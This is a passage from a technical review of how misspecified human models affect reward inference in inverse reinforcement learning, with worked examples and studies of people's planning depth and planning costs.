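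In the proof, a person repeatedly chooses between an option worth 0 and one worth $\theta$, a whole number of at least 1 that the observer doesn't know. A rational person always takes the second option, whatever $\theta$ is, and so reveals nothing more about $\theta$. A noisily rational person takes it with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta\theta})$. This probability is different for every $\theta$, so an observer who knows $\beta$ and has unlimited data can work out $\theta$ exactly. In practice the observer would need a lot of data, because with $\beta=1$ the person takes the second option 99.3 per cent of the time if $\theta=5$ and 99.8 per cent of the time if $\theta=6$.

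The driving task shows the same effect when the driver is shortsighted. A simulated driver had to merge between two slower cars, and an observer who knew the driver's planning horizon had to infer which of four weights the driver put on keeping up speed. The next table gives the information the observer gained, in natural-log units. It also gives a separate method's accuracy in recovering the driver's reward weights, where 1 is a perfect match.

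| Steps the driver plans ahead | Information gained | Match of inferred weights |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.350 |

Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their weight on speed. With a shorter horizon, drivers who cared enough about speed left the road to overtake the car in front, and the others merged. The gains are almost exactly what an observer would get by dividing four equally likely weights into two pairs (0.693), or by separating one weight from the other three (0.562). So the shortsighted drivers' behavior showed whether their weight on speed was above some threshold, but little about its exact value. The near-perfect match in the last column is also less impressive than it looks, because the method started its search at the true weights.

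Chan and colleagues suggest that robots could learn more from people trained to demonstrate tasks shortsightedly. They have not tried this with real people, and they acknowledge that an observer needs a precise model of a bias to benefit from it. Knowing only the type of bias limits the error in the inferred preferences but may not let the observer learn more than it would from a rational person.

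### A guarantee for nearly correct models

Whereas Chan and colleagues compared particular models, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* whether improving a human model must improve the inferred reward. Their rewards depend on a list of numbers $\theta$, whose true values are $\theta^*$. The person follows a policy $\pi^*$, but the observer assumes a policy $\tilde\pi$ and picks the value $\tilde\theta$ that makes the observed actions most likely under it. Hong and colleagues measure the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, and the error in the reward by the squared distance $\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2$.

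The first result, which is discouraging, concerns continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any human model and any set of recorded actions, one can construct a hypothetical person whose policy is as close to the model as one likes, but whose true reward is so far from the inferred one that the squared error is more than half of the largest possible.

To build such a person, Hong and colleagues put a very narrow interval around each recorded action and make the person unusually likely to choose actions inside those intervals, but only if their reward parameter is $\theta^*$. The intervals are so narrow that the policy as a whole barely changes. But they contain all the recorded actions, so an observer who knew about the quirk would infer $\theta^*$, while one who didn't would infer something else. The quirk has to fall on exactly the actions that the observer happened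 to record, which Hong and colleagues reasonably consider unlikely in practice.

Their second result rules out such quirks by assuming strong log-concavity. This requires a graph of $\log\pi(a\mid s;\theta)$ against $\theta$ to curve downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least some positive number $c$. Each action then has at most one peak: if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further never makes the action more likely again. Under this assumption,

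$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[D\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big].$$

Let $L(\theta)$ be the average of $-\log\tilde\pi(a\mid s;\theta)$ over the person's real behaviour, so that a lower $L$ means a better fit. With unlimited data, the observer infers the reward $\tilde\theta$ that minimises $L$. Because of the curvature, $L$ is at least $\frac{c}{2}\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2$ higher at the true reward $\theta^*$ than at $\tilde\theta$. This gap is at most the divergence on the right, because even a perfect fit would lower $L$ from its value at $\theta^*$ by no more than that. Hong and colleagues assume that both policies are log-concave, but this argument needs log-concavity only for the observer's model, which the observer can check.

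The guarantee is more useful when $c$ is larger. Suppose a diner values soup 1 point more than a sandwich, but has a habit that reduces soup orders as much as a 0.4-point drop in soup's value would. With $\beta=1$, the diner orders soup 65 per cent of the time instead of the 73 per cent that noisy rationality predicts. An observer who assumes noisy rationality infers an advantage of 0.6, a squared error of 0.16. If the observer knows that the advantage lies between −3 and 3, then $c\approx0.045$ and the theorem limits the squared error to 0.78. If the advantage could be anywhere between −10 and 10, then $c\approx0.000045$ and the limit is about 770, which guarantees nothing. $c$ is so small over the wider range because a diner who almost always orders the same dish reveals little about how strong the preference is.

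Log-concavity also fails in some ordinary problems. Hong and colleagues give a three-by-three grid in which moving up is optimal when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so even a noisily rational model violates log-concavity.

Two corollaries apply the theorem to particular biases. If the person has a wrong internal dynamics model, the divergence is at most

$$\frac{2|A|R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P,$$

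where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward or penalty at any step and $\Delta_P$ is the largest gap between the person's transition probabilities and the observer's. If the person uses a discount factor $\gamma^*$ and the observer assumes $\tilde\gamma$, the divergence is at most

$$\frac{2|A|R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|.$$

Both limits shrink to zero as the bias does, but they are very loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 4 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the second limit is about 670, which is more than the largest possible divergence between two such policies.

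The experiments are more informative about realistic biases. In three gridworlds, a simulated person could walk past lava to a goal worth 3 or stop at a closer waypoint worth 1, and the observer had to infer the value of the goal. In Lunar Lander, the observer had to infer where the landing pad was. The simulated people underestimated how often they would slip, discounted too steeply, misjudged the engines or had not finished learning to fly. In all these tests, small differences between the person's policy and the observer's model of it led to small errors in the inferred reward.

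Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a network to imitate their pooled play. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. The researchers used the network as the demonstrator and gave the observer a series of human models that mixed near-optimal play with increasing shares of the network's play. The inferred location became more accurate as the network's share rose.

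This is encouraging because nobody designed the players' mistakes. But the last model in the series is identical to the demonstrator, so it was bound to do well, and the earlier models approach it in a straight line. In practice, a researcher who improves one part of a human model may make another part worse. The test also pooled the players, which removed the differences between them, and its reward had only one unknown number.

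### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take a different approach and ask exactly which errors a given human model can tolerate. Let $f$ be the observer's human model and $g$ the person's real planner. The observer sees the policy $g(R^*)$ and, with unlimited data, settles on some reward $R_H$ that explains it, so that $f(R_H)=g(R^*)$. The model $f$ is robust to misspecification with $g$ if four conditions hold:

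- Whatever the true reward $R^*$ is, every $R_H$ that explains the behaviour is equivalent to it.
- The observer would also infer an equivalent reward if $f$ were correct.
- The person never behaves in a way that $f$ treats as impossible.
- $f$ and $g$ are different, since otherwise nothing is misspecified.

Skalse and Abate consider two meanings of "equivalent" for a pair of rewards. The weaker meaning requires the rewards to have the same best policies, and the stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

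A lemma shows that a model $f$ that meets the second condition is robust to $g$ exactly when $g(R)=f(t(R))$ for some transformation $t$ that replaces every reward with an equivalent one. This means the person must behave as the model would predict for someone with equivalent preferences. A wrong $\beta$ meets this condition because it only rescales the rewards.

Skalse and Abate apply the lemma to the three standard models.

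| Observer's human model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None |
| Noisily rational | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong $\beta$ only |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong $\alpha$ only |

If the observer only needs the best policy, the noisily rational model can be wrong in many ways and still work. For example, it works for people whose reliability varies from one situation to the next, because the best action is still their most likely one. Systematic biases can make a worse action the most likely one, as when Alice goes into the donut shop, the shortsighted diner takes the snack and the commuter usually stays on the worse road.

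Inferred preferences can be wrong even when the observer only confuses the two popular noise models. For example, a traveller who takes the direct train for fear of missing a connection fits the maximum causal entropy model. An observer who assumes ordinary noisy rationality will conclude that the direct train is the better route even for a traveller who makes no mistakes.

An inferred reward function that gives the right best policy may still rank the other options wrongly. Suppose a diner values a sandwich at 0, soup at 1 and curry at 3, and orders curry 50 per cent of the time, the sandwich 30 per cent and soup 20 per cent. An observer who assumes the diner is noisily rational correctly infers that curry is the favourite but ranks the sandwich above the soup. An assistant with this reward function would order the sandwich instead of the soup when the curry runs out.

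### Slightly wrong discounting or dynamics

The 2023 paper also proves that an observer with the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities cannot be sure of inferring even the optimal policies correctly. This applies to all three standard models and to most others one might think of. At the time, Skalse and Abate presumed that small errors would still lead to similar rewards. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examined the question and found no such guarantee.

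To show this, they measured the difference between two reward functions with a STARC metric (short for "standardised reward comparison"), which has three steps. The first removes differences that never affect the ranking of policies, namely potential shaping and shifts of reward among an action's possible outcomes. The second rescales each reward function to length 1. The third takes half the distance between the results. A distance of 0 means the two reward functions rank all policies identically, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders.

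In the example of the pooled diners, the observer with balanced data ranked the dishes correctly but misjudged the gaps between them. Its inferred values are at a distance of 0.09 from the diners' true values. The observer with unbalanced data put soup above curry, and its inferred values are at a distance of 0.46.

Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer's discount factor differs even slightly from the person's, no upper bound below 0.5 is guaranteed on the distance between the inferred and true preferences. This holds in every environment where actions affect what happens next. The same is true if the observer's transition probabilities differ from the person's.

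A loan example shows how a tiny error can matter so much. Suppose a person gains 897 points by borrowing now and loses 990 points by repaying one step later. With $\gamma=0.9$, the loan is worth $897-0.9\times990=6$ to them. If the alternative is worth 4 and $\beta=1$, they take the loan 88 per cent of the time.

An observer knows the 897 and the 4 but has to infer how bad repayment is. The observer assumes $\gamma=0.91$. The choices imply that the loan is worth 6, so the observer solves $897-0.91c=6$ and gets $c\approx979$ instead of the true 990. If an assistant then plans with this estimate and the correct discount factor of 0.9, it values the loan at about 16. It will recommend the loan over an alternative worth 10, which leaves the person 4 points worse off.

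An assistant that kept using 0.91 would get this choice right because the two errors cancel. If the same repayment came two steps later, the errors would not cancel, and the assistant would undervalue the loan by about 9 points.

The error is serious because two large amounts almost cancel, so a slightly wrong discount factor greatly changes the difference between them. For any difference in $\gamma$, however small, a large enough loan produces a serious error. Gambles can produce similar errors when the assumed transition probabilities are slightly wrong. A bet with an even chance of winning 1,000 or losing 988 has an expected value of 6, but an observer who thinks the chance of winning is 51 per cent would value it at about 26.

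Skalse and Abate also consider errors that change the person's policy only slightly in every situation. A continuous human model, such as either of the standard noise models, cannot guarantee a good inference after such a change. Suppose a diner values soup 0.01 points more than a sandwich and so orders soup 50.25 per cent of the time. If an unmodelled habit lowers this to 49.75 per cent, the observer infers the opposite preference, which is at a STARC distance of 1 from the true one.

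This result is less worrying than the one about discounting. The diner hardly cares which dish arrives, and loses only 0.01 points if the observer gets the preference wrong. The STARC distance is still the largest possible because STARC rescales every reward function to the same length, however small the stakes. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof relies on rewards very close to zero, and that people are unlikely to have such rewards.

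### Why both sets of results can be true

Hong and colleagues conclude that better human models lead to better inferred rewards, while Skalse and Abate conclude that IRL can be highly sensitive to mild errors in the human model. Their theorems are compatible because they concern different questions.

| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|
| Size of an error | Distance between reward parameters | Distance tied to the worst loss from acting on the wrong reward |
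| Possible rewards | A family in which the data single out one reward | Any reward function, unless the observer can rule some out |
| What the guarantee covers | The average error, if the model is log-concave | Every possible true reward |
| New environments | No guarantee of good decisions | No guarantee, even with the right human model |

In the loan example, inferring a cost of 979 instead of 990 is an error of only about 1 per cent in the parameter, but it has a large effect on the decisions that follow. A more accurate discount factor would reduce the parameter error, as Hong and colleagues predict. Skalse and Abate criticise parameter distance because it can understate an error in this way. It can also overstate one, since doubling every reward produces a large distance but changes no decision. For an assistant that acts on the inferred reward, a measure based on decisions is better,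 although STARC is pessimistic because it focuses on the worst case and does not account for the size of the stakes.

The two groups also treat ambiguity differently. Hong and colleagues assume that the data would determine a unique reward if the human model were right, and say they do this to study misspecification alone. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems violate this assumption, and their own proofs rely heavily on ambiguity. Many pairs of rewards produce identical behaviour at one discount factor but rank policies in opposite orders at another, so whichever reward the observer infers must be far from at least one of the two.

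An observer who knows something about the rewards can rule out many of these pairs. In Lunar Lander, only the position of the landing pad was unknown, so the possible rewards could not include large amounts that almost cancel. Skalse and Abate note in their 2023 paper that their negative results may not hold when the observer can restrict the possible rewards. In the extreme case where only one transition carries any reward, the discount factor does not affect which policies are best.

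Even when rewards are known to be small, a wrong discount factor can cause large errors in the value of distant ones. If no reward exceeds 10, raising $\gamma$ from 0.98 to 0.99 changes the value of a reward one step away by at most 0.1. But a reward of 10 that is fifty steps away is worth 3.6 with the first discount factor and 6.1 with the second. An observer therefore needs a more accurate discount factor to infer what someone wants from a career or a pension than to infer what they want for lunch.

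The two groups largely agree about new environments. Hong and colleagues measure distance between parameters because some environments amplify small differences between rewards, so no limit on the loss would hold in all environments. Skalse and Abate prove that when the transition probabilities or the discount factor change, behaviour in the old environment is compatible with rewards that are a distance of 1 apart in the new one, even if the observer's human model is perfect. Observing the person in more than one environment can help.

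Chan and colleagues' simulations lie between the two. The researchers average over 64 reward functions instead of looking for the worst one, and still find that assuming near-perfect rationality can be worse than learning nothing. The danger is therefore hard to dismiss as a product of contrived rewards. But the biases they simulated were often strong, so the results do not show that slight errors in the human model usually do much harm. None of these studies measures how often real people have rewards that make a slight error harmful.

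An observer can test an application by repeating the inference with slightly different discount factors and transition probabilities to see whether the advice changes. In the loan example, moving from 0.90 to 0.91 would change it. The test cannot reveal the effect of a bias that the observer did not think to vary.

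## Whether inferred limits describe real people

Varying the discount factor shows whether an observer's advice depends on it, but not how the person discounts future rewards. Saying that someone plans five steps ahead, or finds planning effortful, is a psychological claim. Researchers have to test such claims indirectly because nobody can observe the person's true rewards.

| Test | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
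|---|---|---|
| Predicting held-out actions | The model captures regularities in behaviour | Whether they come from rewards or limits |
| Recovering known parameters in simulation | The method would find the limit if the model were true | Whether the model is true of people |
| Changing the limit in an experiment | The estimate responds to a limit of that kind | Whether everyday differences have the same cause |
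| Correlation with outside measures | The estimate relates to something beyond the task | Whether the link runs through rewards or limits |
| Stability over time | The estimate describes the person, not just the day | What the stable trait is |

### When the better predictor is further from the truth

The shortsighted diner described earlier values the distant meal at 10 but, with $\beta=1$, takes the snack worth 4 on 98 per cent of occasions. An observer who assumes noisy rationality infers that the meal is worth 0, which reproduces the 98 per cent exactly. A second observer thinks that the meal is worth 9 and that the diner overlooks distant meals four times out of five. The second observer is nearly right about the meal but predicts the snack only 79 per cent of the time, and so does worse on held-out choices of the same kind.

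The ranking reverses when someone moves the meal to the next table. The diner now takes it almost every time, an outcome to which the second observer assigns a probability of 99 per cent and the first 2 per cent. Held-out actions are therefore more informative when they come from a different kind of situation. But a good score does not guarantee that a model describes the person correctly, since direct imitation, the best predictor in the tests by Kim and colleagues, does not estimate preferences.

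### Making it costly to look ahead

An experimenter can add to a person's limits but cannot set them directly. In *Measuring the Cost of Planning with Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Felso, Jain and Lieder set out to infer how costly each person finds planning. In *Developing and Validating a Model-Based Method for Measuring People’s Subjective Planning Costs*, Felso (2024) then tested the method in an experiment that changed those costs.

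Participants move a spider three steps across a web and win or lose points at each stop. They can click on a stop beforehand to see its value, so the observer sees which values they check as well as the route they take. In the main version, they can win or lose at most 4 points at the first stop and up to 48 at the last, so it makes sense to check the last stops first.

The method takes the game's payoffs as known and uses Bayesian IRL to infer the costs of clicking. These include a fixed cost per click (effort), a cost that grows with how many steps ahead the click is (depth) and a cost for moving the mouse (distance). There is also one cost for clicks that depart from a forward search and another for clicks that depart from a backward search. The method assumes that people know the range of possible payoffs and have settled on a strategy, so it uses only data from later rounds.

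In simulations, the inferred depth costs correlated with the true ones at 0.77, and the inferred effort costs at 0.54. However, when the full model fitted simulated data best, the data were almost as likely to have come from a version with no depth cost as from the full model.

In the experiment, 335 people each played some rounds with a delay after every click and some without. Someone with an added depth cost of 5 and an added effort cost of 2, for example, waited 7 seconds after checking a first stop, 12 after a second and 17 after a last. With delays, the share of clicks on the last stops fell from 75 to 57 per cent, and the average inferred depth cost rose from 1.07 to 1.61.

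Felso then used the inferred parameters to predict whether each person's added depth cost was high or low. The balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for the two groups, was 70 per cent. Guessing would score 50 per cent, so Felso's summary is too generous in describing this as reliable recovery for around 70 per cent of people. All the inferred parameters together explained only 13 per cent of the variation in the added depth cost. The balanced accuracy for the added effort cost was 51 per cent, but that cost also had no clear effect on how much people clicked.

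The result shows that the method can roughly detect a depth cost when there is one, but not that people who naturally look less far ahead do so because planning costs them more. Someone who cares half as much about the points has the same reason to skip a click as someone who finds clicking twice as costly. Felso tried a model that also let people discount later rewards and value points less than proportionally. This model fitted the clicks better by a standard criterion, but simulated players based on it matched people's clicks on the last stops much less well (a correlation of 0.23, compared with 0.59). Felso kept the model with costs alone, so any difference in how much people valued the points would appear as a difference in planning costs.

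### Planning depth rises with practice

The most varied tests of an inferred limit come from a board game. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied people trying to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. Their model of a player scores positions by simple patterns, such as three pieces in a row, and searches ahead along the most promising moves. To represent inattention, it sometimes leaves out a pattern. Planning depth is the length of the best line of play that the search finds.

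The model predicted 41 per cent of the held-out moves of 40 players. It also passed harder tests, on data of a kind that had played no part in fitting it:

- With parameters fitted to each player's games, it predicted which of two moves the player would prefer in 59 per cent of cases. Chance is 50 per cent, and the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult positions.
- The size of its search correlated with how long players took over each move (0.35 on average).
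- The squares it searched correlated with the squares that ten players looked at (0.54 on average).

The eye movements and response times matter most here because they give evidence of how people think, and two models that predict the same moves can imply different thinking.

Thirty people then played five sessions against a computer. Their inferred depth rose by about one move in total, and they overlooked fewer patterns. Their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale used in chess, enough to score about 63 per cent against their earlier selves. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. Depth also rose with experience among 1,000 users of a mobile version, and slower play did not explain the increase in either group.

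In another experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Inferred depth rose with the time limit, as it should if it measures how much people compute, but people did not play any better with more time. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that players also overlooked more patterns when they had longer, which cancelled the benefit of searching deeper. The fitted model shows this increase in overlooked patterns, but nobody predicted it, and it is odd that extra time would make people less attentive.

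The absolute numbers need more caution than the trends. The model fits best with a depth of four to six moves, which is more than players say they plan or earlier studies found. One reason is that the model often keeps searching after its choice has stopped changing. A depth of five therefore doesn't mean a player has worked out five definite moves.

Planning depth also depends on the problem. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, gave people puzzles that required planning between one and eight steps ahead. At every level, a planner with just enough depth to solve the puzzle best explained people's first attempts. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* similarly contrasts the shallow reasoning people use in unfamiliar games with the search of about five moves that fits practised four-in-a-row players.

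Someone who plans one step ahead on an easy puzzle may be able to plan further, because an observer sees only as much planning as the puzzle required. This matters for IRL because an observer usually infers a limit in one setting to interpret choices in another. A planning depth inferred from a board game could be badly wrong for someone choosing a pension. The board game also avoids the hardest part of IRL, which is inferring what people want, since the observer can safely assume that players want to win.

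### Impulsive drivers, explained twice

When the observer must also infer the rewards, outside measures can serve as a check. In *Bridging the Gap Between Self-Report and Behavioral Laboratory Measures*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2024) asked 47 students to drive a simulated car as fast as possible without crashing and to fill in a standard impulsivity questionnaire. More impulsive students scored lower in the driving task ($r=-0.46$). Two traditional laboratory tests of impulsivity, one on waiting for money and one on holding back a response, were almost unrelated to the questionnaire ($r=0.01$ and $0.07$).

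Lee and colleagues then inferred a reward function for each driver with standard adversarial IRL, which assumes planning over the whole future. More impulsive drivers appeared to value driving at top speed close behind another car more highly. They also appeared to value the moments just before they changed lanes to overtake. A few of these inferred rewards predicted the questionnaire scores with a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.48 for simple measures such as speed and number of crashes.

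That comparison favours the inferred rewards, because Lee and colleagues used only those that already correlated with impulsivity in the same 47 people. For example, they divided the combinations of speed and distance into 121 cells and found four whose rewards correlated with impulsivity at about 0.35 or more. If rewards and impulsivity were unrelated, about two cells would still show correlations that large by chance. Repeating the comparison with a new group of drivers would show how much of the 0.72 came from this selection.

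In their highway task, which used the same 47 drivers, Kim and colleagues linked impulsivity to changes in planning depth near other cars, but the reason for the link is unclear. A driver who races up behind a slower car may enjoy the risk, or may not have thought about where both cars will be in three seconds. Either kind of driver could score high on an impulsivity questionnaire. An assistant should warn the driver who has not thought ahead, but a driver who knows the risk and enjoys it would learn nothing from the warning.

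Lee and colleagues leave open whether drivers experience the inferred rewards, and suggest comparing those rewards with activity in brain areas that respond to reward. Kim and colleagues suggest putting drivers under time pressure, which should reduce their inferred depth if that depth measures foresight.

### Whether the trait lasts

In a much larger study, Felso gave 710 people the spider game, a short test of reasoning, and questionnaires on planning, impulsivity, life satisfaction and mental health. Felso had registered the analysis in advance. The inferred costs did not significantly improve predictions of any of the 15 outcomes over those based on age, gender and an intelligence test. The outcomes included questionnaires on how much people plan in daily life, where a link should have been easiest to find.

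Some weak correlations appeared in exploratory analyses, including one of 0.11 between age and the depth cost. This correlation fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant when Felso removed 41 people who only searched forwards from the start. Felso suggests that some older participants may have thought they had to click in the order in which the spider walks. If so, their inferred depth cost partly reflected a misunderstanding of the rules.

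The links may be missing because the inferred costs change from day to day. Felso did not test anyone twice, and calls the comparison with more stable questionnaires a major weakness. Felso reports that Enkavi and colleagues examined many measures of self-control in 2019 and found that people's scores on laboratory tasks were on average less stable over time than their questionnaire answers. This is partly because psychologists have favoured tasks in which nearly everyone shows the same effect. These tasks demonstrate the effect well, but the differences between people are small compared with the noise in each person's score.

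Unstable scores weaken every correlation. If a measure's reliability is the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions, then

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability}_1\times\text{reliability}_2}.$$

Felso's study had about a 97 per cent chance of detecting an effect equivalent to a correlation of 0.22. If the reliability were 0.3 for the inferred cost and 0.8 for a questionnaire, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.15, which the study might well have missed. A true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.29, which it would almost certainly have found. The null result therefore counts against a strong link with everyday planning, but not against a modest one.

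Measurements from the spider game may be more stable than those from older tasks, because people differ a lot in how they play it. In Lee and colleagues' driving task, scores from the two halves of the session agreed fairly well (0.72), but this shows stability only within one sitting. If an assistant will use a person's planning limit for months, the relevant test is to measure the same people again weeks later, preferably in a different task.

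### When goals change instead

Behaviour can also vary because a person wants different things at different times. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, applied this idea to mice in a maze with 127 locations. Ten thirsty mice could find water at the end of one branch, and ten others had no need of water and none in the maze. The reward for being at location $s$ at time $t$ is

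$$r_t(s)=\sum_k\alpha_{k,t}\,u_k(s).$$

Each $u_k$ is a goal map, which assigns each location a fixed reward, and $\alpha_{k,t}$ is the weight of that map at time $t$. The method infers the maps and the weights, and assumes that the weights change gradually.

For the thirsty mice, it found one reward map for water and another for going home. The water map mattered most at the start of a trip, and the home map mattered more after about six seconds. For the other mice, an "explore" map replaced the water map. The changing rewards predicted held-out trips much better than fixed rewards did.

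*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe et al., 2023) argues that goals switch abruptly instead. Its method divides each trip into segments, with one reward function per goal and a fixed probability of switching from each goal to another. It predicted the mice's behaviour better than the method that assumes gradual change. However, it also did better in a simulated test where both methods could use only one goal, so part of its advantage comes from how it solves the ordinary IRL problem, not from the abrupt switches.

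Neither result rules out limits, because both methods assume a noisily rational planner whose ability stays the same. Kim and colleagues do the reverse, giving each driver one fixed reward function and letting planning depth vary. Each method attributes changes in behaviour to whichever factor it lets vary. A third possibility is that the mice had fixed preferences that the model described incompletely. A mouse that always values water when thirsty and home when not would behave as if its goals had changed, but a reward function that included thirst would not need to vary with time.

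The diner example shows what data would separate these explanations. Suppose an observer sees the diner pass up a distant meal each morning and take a nearby one each evening. The diner may be shortsighted, may want a proper meal only in the evening, or may be too tired to plan in the morning. The table gives the probability of taking the meal in each case. The snack is worth 4, the meal is worth 10 unless stated otherwise, and $\beta=1$.

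| Explanation | Far, morning | Near, evening | Near, morning | Far, evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always shortsighted | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Farsighted, but the meal is worth only 2 in the morning | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Shortsighted only in the morning | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The explanations' predictions differ clearly only in the two situations that the observer has not seen. An experimenter who varied the distance and the time of day independently would soon know which explanation was right. Someone could still invent a preference for distant meals in the evening, but few people would find it plausible.

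With mice, the equivalent would be to vary thirst while keeping the water port in place, and separately to make the maze harder to navigate. Ashwood and colleagues' two groups differed in both thirst and the presence of water, so comparing them cannot show the effect of thirst alone. With people, time pressure should mainly affect planning, and a larger prize should mainly affect what the outcome is worth. Neither manipulation perfectly isolates one factor. A larger prize, for example, also gives people a reason to plan harder.

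A more direct approach is to remove the need to plan. In the spider game, the experimenter could uncover the last stops before the spider moves. Someone who had ignored those stops because looking ahead took too much effort should now choose a better route, while someone who did not care about the points would have no reason to. Felso suggests uncovering stops to help people plan, but knows of no study that has tried it.
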